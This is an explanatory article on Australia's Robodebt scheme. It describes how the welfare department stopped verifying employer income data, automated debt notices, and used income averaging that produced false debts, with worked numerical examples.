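# Robodebt: how Australia removed human verification from welfare debt decisions

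## What was Robodebt?

Robodebt is the common name for a debt-recovery program that the Australian government ran from 2015 to 2019 against current and former welfare recipients. A computer system compared the earnings recipients had declared with those their employers had reported to the tax office. If the figures differed and the person did not reply, accepted the employer's figure, or could not explain the difference, the system spread the employer's figure evenly across the fortnights of the period. It then treated the result as the person's real income and raised a debt for any welfare above what that income would have allowed. Many of the debts were wrong, and the method had no basis in law. The government stopped using the method in November 2019 and later refunded the money. The program's official title is the Income Compliance Program, according to Services Australia's guide for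 welfare staff, *Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme*.

Most of what the public knows about the program comes from two investigations. The first, the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023), was a public inquiry led by Catherine Holmes, a former chief justice of Queensland, and had the power to compel documents and testimony. The Parliament of Australia's *Accountability and justice* (2022) had argued for such an inquiry. The government handed over more than 958,000 documents and 115 witnesses gave evidence, according to the Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023), which reprints part of Holmes's text. The second investigation, the National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026), examined the conduct of six people whom Holmes had referred to that agency.

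### Who ran it

Australians claim unemployment benefits, student allowances and pensions through Centrelink, and they report their earnings to it. During Robodebt, Centrelink was part of the Department of Human Services (DHS), which paid the benefits, checked for overpayments and collected debts. A separate Department of Social Services (DSS) was responsible for welfare policy and law, chiefly the Social Security Act 1991. The Australian Taxation Office (ATO) supplied the other half of the data. Employers report to the ATO what they have paid each worker, usually as one sum for a year or part of a year. Officials call these records PAYG data, after the "pay as you go" tax that employers withhold from wages.

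The Department of Human Services (DHS) ran the payments but did not control the rules for them. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme found that DHS developed the proposal, while the Minister for Social Services, then Scott Morrison, put it forward as a Budget measure. DHS had its own minister, Senator Marise Payne. On 22 October 2014, Kathryn Campbell, the head of DHS, and Finn Pratt, the head of the Department of Social Services (DSS), signed an agreement to work "seamlessly together". The National Anti-Corruption Commission observed that the departments cooperated less closely on this proposal than the agreement seems to have envisaged. Five days after the signing, a DHS manager sent DSS an estimate of how many cases the new program might cover. His superior, Mark Withnell, replied to him within minutes, "now we have given away control of it!"

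By the time the program stopped in November 2019, the government had renamed DHS to Services Australia. Soon afterwards it abolished the department and recreated it as an agency within the social services portfolio.

### The fortnightly income test

Australia calculates income support each fortnight from the earnings a recipient declares. Recipients can earn up to a set amount without affecting their payment, and each dollar above that reduces the payment by part of a dollar until nothing is left. The thresholds and rates vary by payment and over time. In a made-up example, a person can earn A$100 a fortnight without losing any benefit, then loses 50 cents for each dollar above that. Earning A$300 in one fortnight reduces that fortnight's payment by A$100. If the person has no work the next fortnight, they receive the full payment, regardless of what they earned in the previous one.

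The statute ties the calculation to income "first earned, derived or received" in the fortnight. In the overview to her report, reprinted in *RoboDebt Royal Commission Findings* (2023), Holmes explained that this is because the payments exist to support people in their periods of real need, so someone who earns little or nothing in a fortnight should get help in that fortnight. She also acknowledged that declaring income correctly can be hard. Casual workers have irregular shifts, and an employer's pay period may not match the Centrelink fortnight. Some people did receive too much, by mistake or otherwise, and a government that pays benefits has good reason to look for such cases.

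### A discrepancy is a lead

The Department of Human Services (DHS) looked for overpayments through data matching, which Commonwealth welfare agencies have used for more than 30 years, as the National Anti-Corruption Commission noted in 2026. IDM's *Robodebt report highlights automation risk* describes how the exchange worked from 2015 to 2019. For each year, DHS listed everyone who had received a welfare payment or owed the department money, together with their partners. The Australian Taxation Office added the pay-as-you-go (PAYG) data it held on each person and sent the file back. DHS then compared the employers' figures with what the recipients had declared.

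Overpayment is only one of many possible causes of a discrepancy between the income an employer reported and the income a recipient declared. The employer's figure might cover a whole financial year, which in Australia runs from July to June, because the law did not require employers to state the period of work more precisely. The recipient's declarations cover only the fortnights on benefit. For example, a woman might work from July to December, lose her job, claim benefits from January and truthfully declare that she is earning nothing. Her tax record for the year would show six months of wages, while her Centrelink record would show none. She would owe nothing, but somebody would have to find out when she earned the money to establish that.

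Before 2015, DHS compliance officers manually checked the files that looked most likely to contain a large overpayment. They checked about 20,000 files a year.

### The Budget measure

Data matching produced far more discrepancies than DHS could review. In an email of 12 November 2014, quoted by the National Anti-Corruption Commission, DHS manager Jan Bailey wrote that there were matches for 260,000 people for the 2013–14 financial year and that the department could do about 30,000 reviews. The rest were not reviewed. On 24 October, a colleague had counted 866,857 matches from the three financial years between July 2010 and June 2013 that nobody had followed up. That number went into the proposal and stayed there. Withnell guessed that the savings over four years would approach A$1 billion.

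The idea suited the government's priorities. The conservative coalition that won office in September 2013 had listed budget control and debt reduction as its second priority, and in January 2015 Morrison told an interviewer that he planned to be a "strong welfare cop on the beat". The government expected a package in the May 2015 Budget, Strengthening the Integrity of Welfare Payments, to save A$1.7 billion over five years. Most of the savings were to come from Robodebt, under the title Employment Income Matching. The package also brought in federal police officers to work on welfare fraud, and ministers often mentioned the two measures together.

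The A$1.7 billion was a forecast for the whole package, although *The Robodebt Scandal* (Colquhoun, 2023) describes it as money that Robodebt raised. The proposal that went to Cabinet put gross savings from the 866,857 reviews alone at A$1.1 billion, or roughly A$1,270 a review. According to the overview in *RoboDebt Royal Commission Findings*, Holmes thought the reasoning behind such sums was unsound. It treated hundreds of thousands of discrepancies as hundreds of thousands of debts. It also left out the manual reviews of those same years, in which officers had chosen the most suspicious files and had probably already found most of the overpaid money. The government nevertheless extended the program in its next two mid-year budget updates, eventually covering earnings from 2017–18, but the savings never came close to the forecast.

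### Timeline

The program went through four versions, each with its own official name. The dates below run from the first internal papers to 11 March 2026, when the National Anti-Corruption Commission published *NACC publishes investigation report into Robodebt referrals* (2026).

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| January–March 2014 | Officers in the compliance branch of DHS write the first papers on the idea. |
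| Late 2014 | DHS takes the proposal to DSS, whose lawyers doubt that averaging fits the legislation. |
| 20 February 2015 | Morrison authorises DHS to develop the proposal further. |
| 25 March 2015 | The Cabinet committee on spending approves it for the May Budget. |
| 2015 to mid-2016 | First version, the **PAYG Manual Intervention Process**: pilots, then reviews that staff run by hand. |
| July 2016 | Second version, the **Online Compliance Intervention** (OCI), opens to a limited group. Full release follows in September. |
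| December 2016–January 2017 | News media fill with accounts of false debts. The Commonwealth Ombudsman, who handles complaints about federal agencies, starts an investigation and reports in April. |
| February 2017 | Third version, **Employment Income Confirmation**, replaces the OCI. |
| September 2018 | Fourth version, **Check and Update Past Income**, begins. |
| November 2019 | The government stops raising debts solely on averaged income. The Federal Court declares, in a case brought by Deanna Amato, that such averages cannot establish a debt. |
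| May 2020 | The government announces refunds and cancels unpaid debts. |
| November 2020 | It settles a class action on the day set for trial. |
| August 2022–July 2023 | The Royal Commission sits and reports. |
| 11 March 2026 | The National Anti-Corruption Commission finds serious corrupt conduct by two of the six people referred to it. |

The National Anti-Corruption Commission uses the name OCI for everything from 2015 onwards, while most other writers use it only for the online version of July 2016. Sources also differ on the end date. The government stopped raising debts based on averages alone in November 2019, but some writers date the scheme's end to May 2020, when the government committed to undoing the debts.

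The pace of interventions increased with the online version. In a November 2016 press release, which Colquhoun quotes, the Minister for Human Services, Alan Tudge, celebrated a rise from 20,000 interventions a year to 20,000 a week.

### How many people, how many debts

Published figures for the scale of Robodebt range from about 380,000 to more than half a million, in large part because sources count different things.

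*RoboDebt Royal Commission Findings* reports in its overview that the government refunded A$746 million to about 381,000 people, who had paid something towards a debt based wholly or partly on averaging. The count of 381,000 excludes people who received a debt notice but never paid. Justice Bernard Murphy of the Federal Court included them when he approved the class action settlement in June 2021, and said the government had wrongly asserted debts against about 433,000 people. By these two counts, about 50,000 people had a false debt recorded against them but paid none of it.

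According to *A Trust Framework for Government Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2022), the government agreed to refund or cancel 470,000 incorrect debts. The number of people who had these debts is lower because one person could have more than one.

"More than 500,000" is the least precise of the four figures. The Prime Minister of Australia's July 2023 statement, *Final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme*, applies it to "victims", who can include people without a debt. Information Age's *Centrelink trials AI to detect fraud, prioritise debts* also gives "more than half a million", but for inaccurate debts. The judge's 433,000 is the better figure for the number of people wrongly pursued. The Budget proposal's 866,857 is not comparable with these counts, because it was the number of possible overpayments that nobody had yet investigated.

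### Fixed rules

Robodebt did not use artificial intelligence, although its nickname often leads people to think of it as an early AI failure. Programmers had written a set of business rules, and the computer applied them to each file. The Royal Commission engaged Elea Wurth, a partner at the consulting firm Deloitte, to analyse the system, and the firm published its study as *Use of data and automation in the Robodebt Scheme*. Wurth told the commission's hearings in March 2023 that the automation was "relatively basic" and could not learn from its mistakes or become more accurate over time, as The New Daily's *Department withheld key robodebt advice from Commonwealth Ombudsman* (2023) reported.

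Holmes accepted this account. iTnews' *Robodebt report calls for automated decision-making review body* quotes her calling the system "extremely rigid" because the rules, once coded, stayed in place until a person changed them. A rule that gave wrong results for people with irregular earnings would therefore keep doing so, at 20,000 letters a week, until DHS changed it.

The government once hoped to use artificial intelligence. Colquhoun recounts that it consulted Data61, the data science arm of the national science agency, and dropped the plan after Data61 warned that the data might not be good enough.

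*The flawed algorithm at the heart of Robodebt* (2023), an AIhub article by three academics, explains that programs that derive their own rules from data are less predictable than hand-written ones and tend to absorb prejudices in the data. Robodebt's rules were hand-written, so there was no training data to search for hidden bias. The article traces the fault to a political culture that saw welfare recipients as potential cheats. In 2025 Information Age reported that Centrelink was testing two machine-learning tools, one to detect fraud and one to decide which debts to pursue first. Services Australia says a trained analyst reviews the claims that its fraud model flags.

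## What did staff check before, and what was removed?

Until July 2015, DHS raised a debt over a discrepancy only after a compliance officer had tried to find out what the recipient earned each fortnight. The officer checked the department's own file, asked the recipient and, if necessary, wrote to the employer. After that, DHS stopped asking employers and left recipients to supply the figures. Officers applied the new method by hand for a year before DHS put the process online.

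The fullest description of the old procedure is in *Centrelink’s automated debt raising and recovery system*, by the acting Commonwealth Ombudsman, Richard Glenn (2017). Holmes later criticised how Glenn reached his conclusions about the scheme, but he took the steps of the procedure from DHS's guidelines and briefings, and they match the shorter account in her overview.

### Choosing the files

DHS told Glenn that it sent the ATO about 80 million identities and received about six million matches. Eighty million is more than three times Australia's population, presumably because one person can appear under several names and addresses. DHS kept only matches that the ATO rated in its top three confidence levels. Mistaken identity was rare, at around 20 cases a year.

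Software then put dates into a standard format and ignored trivial differences, such as an employer's name with and without "Pty Ltd", the Australian company suffix. It scored each remaining discrepancy for the likelihood of a debt, based on its size and how much of the year the person had spent on benefits, and dropped those below a minimum amount. About 300,000 discrepancies a year remained, and compliance officers took on roughly the 20,000 with the highest scores.

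Robodebt changed the work that followed a data match, but changed little about the matching itself. Glenn was satisfied that DHS used the same ATO data, matching rules and scoring before and after 2015.

### What a compliance officer did

The officer first checked the recipient's file. Many discrepancies had a simple explanation that a person could find in minutes. For example, a recipient might have declared wages from "Maccas" when the ATO had them under the company's registered name. A search of the business register or a short conversation would show that these were the same employer and that the recipient had declared the money. Employment dates could also be misleading. Glenn gives the example of a student who works two weeks in every holiday for the same firm, which reports a single period of employment from the first day to the last.

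If the file did not settle the matter, the officer contacted the recipient. Where an overpayment still looked possible, DHS sent a formal notice under the Social Security (Administration) Act 1999 demanding payslips or other documents. A current recipient who ignored the notice could lose the payment, and a former recipient risked up to 12 months in prison unless they had been unable to comply or had a reasonable excuse. Robodebt dropped these notices, so in this respect the old procedure was harsher.

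If the recipient did not send the payslips, or the payslips left their earnings unclear, the officer used the department's legal powers to obtain payroll records from the employer. These showed what the person had earned each fortnight. If the employer had no records, the officer could try other third parties.

The officer then typed the fortnightly earnings into a DHS program called Multical, which worked out what the person should have received. If the person had received more than that, the officer raised a debt. The officer could also add a 10 per cent penalty, which DHS called a recovery fee, but only if satisfied that the person had withheld information or had knowingly or recklessly failed to declare income. This safeguard was weaker in practice, because until shortly before Glenn's report DHS added the fee automatically unless the person belonged to an exempt group or gave personal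 reasons for the error.

These enquiries cleared many people. In a related Centrelink matching program, according to figures Glenn cites, staff took no further action on 17 per cent of discrepancies in 2007–08 and 25.5 per cent in 2009–10 after contacting the person.

### Averaging as a last resort

Officers sometimes averaged income, but the DHS guidelines let them spread an annual figure over the debt period only after they had tried every possible means of finding the actual income. The guidelines warned that the result could be wrong if the person had worked for only part of the year or if their pay had varied greatly. They told officers to find out which periods the person had worked and average only within those, and reminded them that they needed evidence of a legally recoverable debt.

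Holmes explains in *RoboDebt Royal Commission Findings* that before Robodebt, officers used averaging in limited circumstances, and often with the recipient's agreement that the figure reflected what they had really earned. Someone on a steady wage could readily agree to that. A recipient's agreement gave officers evidence of actual earnings, which averaging alone did not provide.

In February 2017 DHS told Glenn that both its manual and its online systems had averaged income since the early 1980s where it lacked detailed information. The arithmetic was the same, but under Robodebt DHS averaged without first looking for better evidence. An officer who had already written to the recipient and the employer would know that such evidence was probably unavailable.

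### The plan to drop verification

In an internal DHS email of 12 November 2014, which the National Anti-Corruption Commission reproduces, Jan Bailey proposed calculating debts automatically from ATO data "without verification from employers". She contrasted this with the "traditional method", which required verification from the employer, the recipient or both. At that stage she expected officers to keep using the traditional method for the highest-risk files and to use the new one only for people they would otherwise never have reached.

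A December 2014 draft of the Budget proposal presented the change as deregulation because recipients and third parties would have to produce fewer documents. The change did reduce this work for employers. In an internal email that November, a DSS official wrote that the idea would let DHS "bypass the current detailed investigation" of fortnightly income and leave the recipient to accept or challenge the result.

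According to Glenn, DHS expected to become more efficient by no longer requesting information from employers and other third parties, sending its letters automatically, moving most of the calculation online, and having recipients enter their own earnings. Only the first of these changes removed a source of evidence.

### The 2015 pilots

DHS piloted the new approach in two stages in 2015, with staff doing by hand what the computer would later do. The first stage involved 1,000 people from a random sample of those with debts for 2010–11. Before contacting each person, staff at one site spread the person's earnings over the period, so the result was ready when the person rang. At the other site, staff did the calculation during the call. The second stage involved 1,600 people from several risk categories and three financial years. Contact-centre staff worked out the simpler debts on the phone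 and passed those that needed Multical to a processing team.

The pilot also tested a new letter and whether recipients would accept the ATO's figures. DHS reported that 69.6 per cent of the interventions ended in a debt, averaging A$2,546. Half of the people who made contact chose to proceed using the ATO data. There were 45 appeals, which DHS noted was below the usual rate.

None of this established that people owed the money. Staff had relied on employers' annual figures whenever a recipient did not reply, so the 69.6 per cent measures how often the method produced a debt. To find out how often the debt was right, DHS would have had to obtain payroll records for a sample of cases, which its officers knew how to do. The low number of appeals is also weak evidence, since only about 40 per cent of people had responded to the first letter. By the time of the pilot report, review officers had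 finished eight of the appeals and changed the result in seven, mostly because of slight miscalculations.

DHS completed that report on 25 August 2015, five months after the Cabinet committee had approved the measure and eight weeks after the next stage had begun. Holmes found that DHS launched the full online system in September 2016 without properly evaluating either the pilots or the manual program that followed them. When Glenn asked in 2017 whether DHS had modelled how many debts would be too high and how many too low, DHS said it had not.

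### The manual program of 2015–16

On 1 July 2015 DHS began working through 100,000 discrepancies, the next most suspicious after the 20,000 or so that officers reviewed each year. Compliance officers handled these cases too, but they no longer sent legal notices or asked employers for payroll records. DHS sent each recipient a letter describing the discrepancy, with a number to ring and a warning that it would use the ATO information if it heard nothing within 21 days. If the recipient did not respond, or gave an incomplete answer, an officer averaged the ATO figure and calculated a debt from the result.

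When default averaging began, an officer still handled every case, but DHS had removed the step in which the officer might learn that the figure was wrong. DHS adopted this method before automation made it much cheaper to apply, which matters because Robodebt is commonly described as a failure of automation.

The officers still provided one safeguard, because everyone who responded in this period spoke to a person who could listen to an explanation, judge it, say what evidence would help and enter the figures correctly. Glenn thought DHS managers had failed to see how much depended on those conversations when they judged the online system ready. He also pointed out that the manual program had handled higher-risk files, so the remaining cases were likely to include a larger share of people who owed nothing.

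### How the online version worked

The Online Compliance Intervention (OCI) removed the conversation between staff and recipients. Deloitte's *Robodebt Process Maps*, which the Royal Commission published, show how data passed between DHS and the ATO and how DHS used it to raise debts. Glenn's report follows the process as a recipient would have experienced it, and it is easy to look for the old steps there.

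**Selection.** From July 2016 DHS released all its remaining files into OCI, beginning with about 1,000. It first reran the data match, in case someone had amended a tax return, but it no longer excluded people with low risk scores. It did exclude some groups, including people who were in mourning, affected by a natural disaster or legally blind. It planned to have staff help others, such as recipients who lived in remote areas or needed an interpreter.

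**File check.** No officer read the file before DHS wrote to the recipient. The programmers had designed OCI to skip any fortnight for which DHS had already verified the income. This partly replaced the file check, but only when the earlier verification was in a form the program could use.

The system sent a letter to the recipient's account on myGov, the government's online portal, or to the last address on record. It sent a reminder after 14 days if the person had not gone online. Nobody phoned the recipient, and the letter did not include a phone number until 20 January 2017.

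DHS no longer used its powers to get payroll records from employers. Recipients had no such powers, and some needed records from businesses that had closed or changed hands.

Recipients who logged in could confirm or correct the ATO's income figures. OCI accepted corrections within set tolerances and flagged others as errors for a compliance officer. If someone entered income for only some fortnights, OCI spread the remaining income over the other fortnights. If the person did not log in, it spread the whole sum over the period the employer had reported.

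No officer had to approve a debt before the program generated the debt notice and started the normal recovery process, which could end with referral to a private debt collector.

Averaging had been the exception, but by 27 January 2017 DHS had used it to raise debts against 99,404 people, or 76 per cent of those who had been through OCI, according to DHS figures that Holmes quotes. Some of them had logged in and confirmed a correct annual total without knowing that DHS would average it across fortnights.

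The case of a woman Glenn calls Ms H shows what the missing file check could have caught. Her former employer had told the ATO that she worked there for the whole of 2010–11. She did not respond to the first letter, OCI averaged her wages across the year, and DHS demanded A$5,874.53. But she had left the job in November 2010, when she moved away. DHS had contacted the employer on 6 December 2010 and recorded her last day as 26 November. An officer who opened the file before writing to her could have found that note.

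Instead she had to prove it again. She uploaded bank statements and an employment contract, and tried to get payslips from a business that had since changed owners several times. When she asked DHS to contact the employer, an officer told her this was her responsibility. Another officer had already reassessed the case and wrongly concluded that she had worked the full year. A debt collector wrote to her in December. On 18 January 2017 DHS manually reassessed the case again and reduced the debt to zero.

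### The five differences

Holmes drew the contrast between the old practice and Robodebt under five heads:

1. DHS treated the employer's report to the ATO as its primary source on income. It could raise a debt on that report without confirmation from the employer or the recipient.
2. Recipients had to disprove the figure, whereas officers had previously investigated it. Those who failed faced a debt and possibly the 10 per cent penalty.
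3. DHS averaged automatically whenever it had no alternative figures that it accepted. Officers had formerly done so in limited circumstances, often with the recipient's consent.
4. DHS expected most cases to run entirely online, with as little involvement from its own staff as possible, and preferably none.
5. DHS pursued several past years together, going back about five years, where it had previously reviewed cases year by year.

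She considered the change in the status of the employer's figure the most important, and the other changes support her view. If DHS had still treated that figure as a lead to follow up, it could have sent letters by computer and accepted answers online without raising debts against people who didn't reply. Automation and the review of payments from years earlier caused harm because nobody had to confirm the figure.

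The savings depended on removing staff from the process. But when Tudge celebrated the jump from 20,000 interventions a year to 20,000 a week, he was comparing investigations completed by officers in 2014 with "interventions" that, in late 2016, could be computer-generated letters nobody had opened. DHS estimated that it would carry out about 783,000 interventions in the 2016–17 financial year. During 2016 it sent OCI debt notices to 126,571 people, about as many as its officers would have investigated in six years.

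### What staff still did

The Royal Commission concluded that there was "no meaningful human intervention in the calculation and notification of debts" under OCI (chapter 17, p. 477, quoted by AIhub). According to AIhub, Holmes found that DHS consequently issued debts based on incorrect or wrongly applied data without any review.

The word "meaningful" is needed because staff still worked on OCI cases. Compliance officers examined entries that the program flagged as errors, then either fixed the problem and returned the case to the system or assessed the evidence themselves. When a recipient denied having worked for a listed employer, the online process was supposed to stop until an officer had called. Officers also ran a helpline, guided some callers through the screens and reassessed debts when new evidence came in, with no limit on the number of reassessments.

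But nearly all of this work started only when the recipient did something. Someone who had moved and never saw the letter could go from selection to debt notice without any DHS employee looking at the case. A compliance officer who doubted a figure could phone to check it, but the program could only apply its fixed rules.

Even people who asked for help did not always reach someone who could give it. DHS told its general customer service staff to direct callers back to the website first, and to refer those who were struggling to the compliance helpline. Glenn found a similar instruction on many recipients' records: "if customer contacts please refer them to their online account". A casual worker he calls Ms D had payslips and a diary of her hours but could not work out where to enter them. She told him that she requested a reassessment online on 3 November 2016 and received a text message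 at 2 am the next day confirming the debt of A$2,203.24. Eleven days later she asked again, and a specialist used her payslips to recalculate the debt as A$332.21.

Glenn nevertheless thought that the accuracy of OCI compared well with the manual process. About 20 per cent of the people DHS contacted had no debt once they had explained the discrepancy, much the same as in earlier years. The comparison is weaker than it looks because the 20 per cent includes only people who gave an explanation. Anyone who did not respond could be given a debt based on averaged income, however little they owed. In earlier years, an officer would then have asked the employer.

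### Faults in the software

OCI also made errors unrelated to the decision to average. Holmes lists several that DHS had not fixed when it released the system in full. The program sometimes deleted details of income recipients had already declared. It treated certain allowances and payments wrongly. It also failed to match some employers' names, so it treated one job as two and counted the earnings twice.

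The duplicated employers show most clearly what the department lost when officers stopped checking the matches. Employer names had always differed between the two sets of records, and the software was no worse at reconciling them than before. But until July 2015 an officer dealt with the names it failed to match. Under OCI, a mismatch could become part of a debt unless the recipient noticed it and knew how to correct it.

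Glenn had been more favourable about the program. He judged that its rules comprehensively covered income such as leave payments, allowances and termination payments, and could calculate a debt accurately if the recipient entered every figure correctly. That was a lot to expect of recipients using screens that DHS had not tested with users before the full release. It had scheduled that testing for 2017. Recipients had trouble uploading documents, and the platform went down at times. According to Holmes, the department's compliance officers also struggled with it.

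### The redesigns of 2017 and 2018

After the bad press of December 2016 and January 2017, DHS rebuilt the online system twice. The table compares the four versions of the scheme with the procedure they replaced.

| Version | Who contacted the recipient | Who entered the income | Who calculated the debt | If nobody replied |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before July 2015 | A compliance officer, with a legal notice if needed | The officer, from payslips or payroll records | The officer, using Multical | The officer asked the employer, and averaged only as a last resort |
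| Manual program, 2015–16 | DHS by letter, asking the recipient to ring | The officer, from what the recipient supplied | The officer | The officer averaged the ATO figure |
| OCI, 2016 | The computer, by online message or ordinary letter | The recipient, online | The computer, except in cases it passed to an officer | The computer averaged the ATO figure and issued a debt notice |
| Employment Income Confirmation, 2017 | DHS by registered letter, then an officer by phone | The recipient online, or an officer | The computer in simple cases, an officer in complex or disputed ones | DHS averaged the ATO figure |
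| Check and Update Past Income, 2018 | DHS by letter, then an officer by phone | The recipient online, or an officer | The computer, or an officer in cases that staff handled | DHS averaged the ATO figure |

Employment Income Confirmation, the February 2017 version, was a clear improvement for anyone who answered. The Digital Transformation Agency, a government body that advises on online services, helped DHS redesign the screens and letters, and the team tested them with 26 users. Recipients now had 28 days from receiving the letter, instead of 21 days from the date on it. DHS sent the first letter and first reminder by registered mail, checked its other programs and the electoral roll for newer addresses, and tried to phone people who had not finished after a second reminder.

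The department also made it easier to supply evidence. It had always accepted bank statements in principle, although some recipients told Glenn that staff had insisted on payslips. The new screens had a calculator for people with only bank statements. Bank statements show pay after tax, so the program added back the tax the ATO had on record to estimate the gross wage. Officers took over if the recipient disputed any part of the assessment, had unusual kinds of income, or had neither payslips nor bank statements.

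Averaging remained in the design. The new screens warned recipients that DHS would apply the ATO data if they did not accept the provisional result within 14 days. However, DHS paused OCI in January 2017 while it worked on the problems, according to the National Anti-Corruption Commission. The program restarted after Glenn's report in April, and DHS resumed averaging in August.

The old procedure required DHS to use its legal powers to obtain income records whenever a recipient could not supply adequate evidence. Glenn recommended that DHS restore this step for people who had made a genuine effort to get the records and failed, or whom it would be unreasonable to ask. *Centrelink’s Automated Debt Raising and Recovery System* (2019), a follow-up by Glenn's successor, Michael Manthorpe, reports that DHS wrote a staff guideline in May 2017 and that officers had used the powers in about 570 cases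 by December 2018. Manthorpe accepted this as compliance. Over nearly the same period, from February 2017 to October 2018, DHS completed 253,394 reviews that ended in a debt, so it used the powers about once for every 440 debts.

DHS brought staff back into the process to a much greater extent than it restored their powers. It took on 500 temporary staff for compliance work in September 2017 and another 1,000 in early 2018. By the second half of 2018, callers to the helpline waited about 50 seconds. Holmes took the recruitment as a sign that the online component had failed, since the scheme's savings depended on using few staff. The new staff helped recipients respond. Before raising a debt against someone who had not responded, DHS now required proof that the person had received the letter, and an officer had to try to call them at least twice. If the calls failed, DHS could still average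 the person's income.

### The PwC review

In February 2017 DHS also hired PricewaterhouseCoopers (PwC), an accounting and consulting firm, for A$853,859 to review its compliance work. DHS expected the review to take about eight weeks. PwC's proposal included a question about the legal basis of the department's compliance rules, and both the proposal and the contract provided for a final report. The pilots had never been evaluated, and the National Anti-Corruption Commission found that PwC's work did not cover the accuracy of debts calculated by averaging or the effect of averaging more often.

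Jason McNamara, the DHS manager who said he had probably set the scope, told the commission that he was "buying arms, legs and brains" more than any particular product. PwC's team worked in the department's offices, close to McNamara and his superior, deputy secretary Malisa Golightly. Money soon took priority. On 9 March McNamara wrote that Golightly wanted to know how DHS could increase revenue while limiting outlays over the next few weeks, and that the pressure came from the secretary and the minister. That evening Shane West, a PwC partner, told a colleague that DHS expected to fall well short of its savings targets. The consultants helped develop new criteria for identifying people more likely to have debts.

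By 10 April PwC had a draft of its report and was also preparing a slide presentation for the minister's office. The written report never got past a late draft. InDaily's *Nod and a wink to bury negative robodebt report* (2023) reports that the department told PwC a visual presentation would be enough. When West gave evidence about this to the Royal Commission, Holmes replied that his account "challenges credulity". Crikey (2023) traces the decision to June 2017, when Kathryn Campbell, the head of DHS, told PwC that it need not finalise the report. The National Anti-Corruption Commission later examined the episode and found no corrupt conduct by Campbell. After the Royal Commission reported, PwC said it would repay the fee.

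In 2019 Manthorpe gave a milder explanation, writing that the consultants had reviewed the system step by step alongside DHS staff and that there was therefore no final evaluation report. He was still satisfied that DHS had evaluated the program. His explanation fits poorly with the contract, which called for a report, and with the draft that already existed. The review also left out the accuracy of averaging, so it could not show whether people owed the money the department was claiming.

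### Check and Update Past Income

DHS stopped sending letters under the 2017 version in mid-September 2018 and began gradually releasing its successor, Check and Update Past Income. The new screens were much more candid. Recipients who had neither payslips nor bank statements saw an explanation of averaging and a warning that the result might differ from their real pay. If they continued, DHS showed a further message asking whether they were sure and warning that they might pay back more than they needed to. They could also ask for more time or ring the compliance line.

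DHS also cleared some people without contacting them, using a tool introduced in July 2018 that estimated the outcome of a case. In a trial on 2,155 cases, the tool correctly identified 93 per cent of the discrepancies that turned out to involve no debt. By December DHS had closed about 67,000 cases this way. The new online system also ended a review as soon as the recipient resolved the discrepancy by correcting an employer's name or the dates of work. About 500 people had their reviews end this way by mid-December.

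These filters automated a small part of what officers had once done with a file, and they show that automation could spare people an unnecessary demand. They did not help people whose cases passed the filters and who never replied. The department told these people on its website that it would divide the ATO's amount by the number of fortnights they had worked.

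## Why does averaging create false debts?

Dividing a person's wages by the number of fortnights gives the right debt if they earned the same amount every fortnight and were on benefit throughout, but few recipients did. Under the fortnightly income test, earnings count only if they are above the free amount and the person was on benefit when they earned them. Averaging moves earnings between fortnights, so it can count money that the test excludes and create a false debt.

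### The rule as a formula

Call the full fortnightly payment B, the amount a person can earn without losing any of it F, and the share of each further dollar that comes off the payment t. For someone who earns y in a fortnight, where y is more than F,

payment = B − t × (y − F)

If y is F or less, the person receives B. The payment never falls below zero. Real payments had extra steps and credits, but this is the core of the test.

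Averaging leaves the formula alone and changes what goes into it. In place of each fortnight's y, the computer used

average = total wages in the period ÷ number of fortnights in the period

and compared the resulting entitlement with what Centrelink had paid. Glenn may well have been right that OCI's rules reproduced the income test correctly. But a correct formula still gives a wrong debt if the fortnightly income is wrong, and an average does not record what anyone earned in any particular fortnight. The tax office has less need of that detail, because it assesses a year's income as a whole.

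### A false debt of A$4,550

In a simplified case with invented numbers, B is A$500, F is A$100 and t is 0.5. A woman earns A$1,600 a fortnight for 13 fortnights and claims no benefit. Her job then ends, and for the next 13 fortnights she earns nothing and receives A$500 a fortnight in benefit. She declares everything correctly and owes nothing.

Her employer reports A$20,800 for the year, which averages A$800 a fortnight over 26 fortnights. The formula takes 0.5 × (800 − 100), or A$350, off each payment, so the computer calculates that she should have received only A$150 a fortnight while on benefit. Over 13 fortnights this produces a false debt of A$4,550. The 10 per cent penalty brings it to A$5,005.

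The average is also wrong for the fortnights when she worked, because it is half her real wage. That error doesn't help her, since she wasn't receiving a payment then that a lower income could have increased.

With these numbers, anyone who worked for half the year and spent the other half on benefit with no earnings would appear to owe money once their wages passed A$2,600, which is 26 times the free amount. At A$28,600 or more, they would appear to owe back all of their benefit.

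The woman in the example would not have had a false debt if her employer had reported that the job lasted 13 fortnights. The computer would have divided A$20,800 by 13, got her true pay of A$1,600 a fortnight, and assigned none of it to the fortnights she was on benefit. But employers did not have to report exact dates. Even accurate start and end dates do not help someone with long gaps between periods of work, such as a student who works for the same firm every holiday.

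Partial evidence helped less than a recipient might expect, because OCI spread the remaining income evenly across the fortnights without an entry. If the woman entered payslips for ten of her 13 working fortnights, OCI would spread the other A$4,800 across 16 fortnights, at A$300 each. DHS would still claim A$1,300 from her for months in which she earned nothing.

### When the average is right, and when it misses a debt

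The table uses the same invented numbers for people who are on benefit all year. "Reduction" means the total that should come off their payments over 26 fortnights.

| Earnings per fortnight | Correct reduction | Reduction using the average | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| A$300 every time | A$2,600 | A$2,600 | Correct |
| A$200 and A$1,000 in turn | A$6,500 | A$6,500 | Correct in total, wrong in each fortnight |
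| A$0 and A$200 in turn | A$650 | A$0 | Misses A$650 |
| A$0 and A$1,600 in turn | A$6,500 | A$9,100 | A$2,600 too much |

Extra earnings reduce the payment only when fortnightly earnings are between A$100 and A$1,100. Above that range, the payment is already zero. Within it, each extra dollar reduces the payment by the same amount, so moving dollars from one fortnight to another doesn't change the year's total payment if both fortnights stay in the range. That is why averaging fortnights of A$200 and A$1,000 happens to create no false debt.

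Suppose the person who earns nothing and A$200 in alternate fortnights declares none of it. Centrelink should have withheld A$50 in each of the 13 fortnights with earnings. But the average is exactly A$100, the free amount, so the computer finds no debt. Averaging has applied the unused free amounts from the fortnights without earnings to the fortnights with earnings, which the person had no right to do. For someone who alternates between nothing and A$1,600, the upper bend matters more. Part of each A$1,600 could not reduce the payment any further, and averaging moves that part into fortnights where it can.

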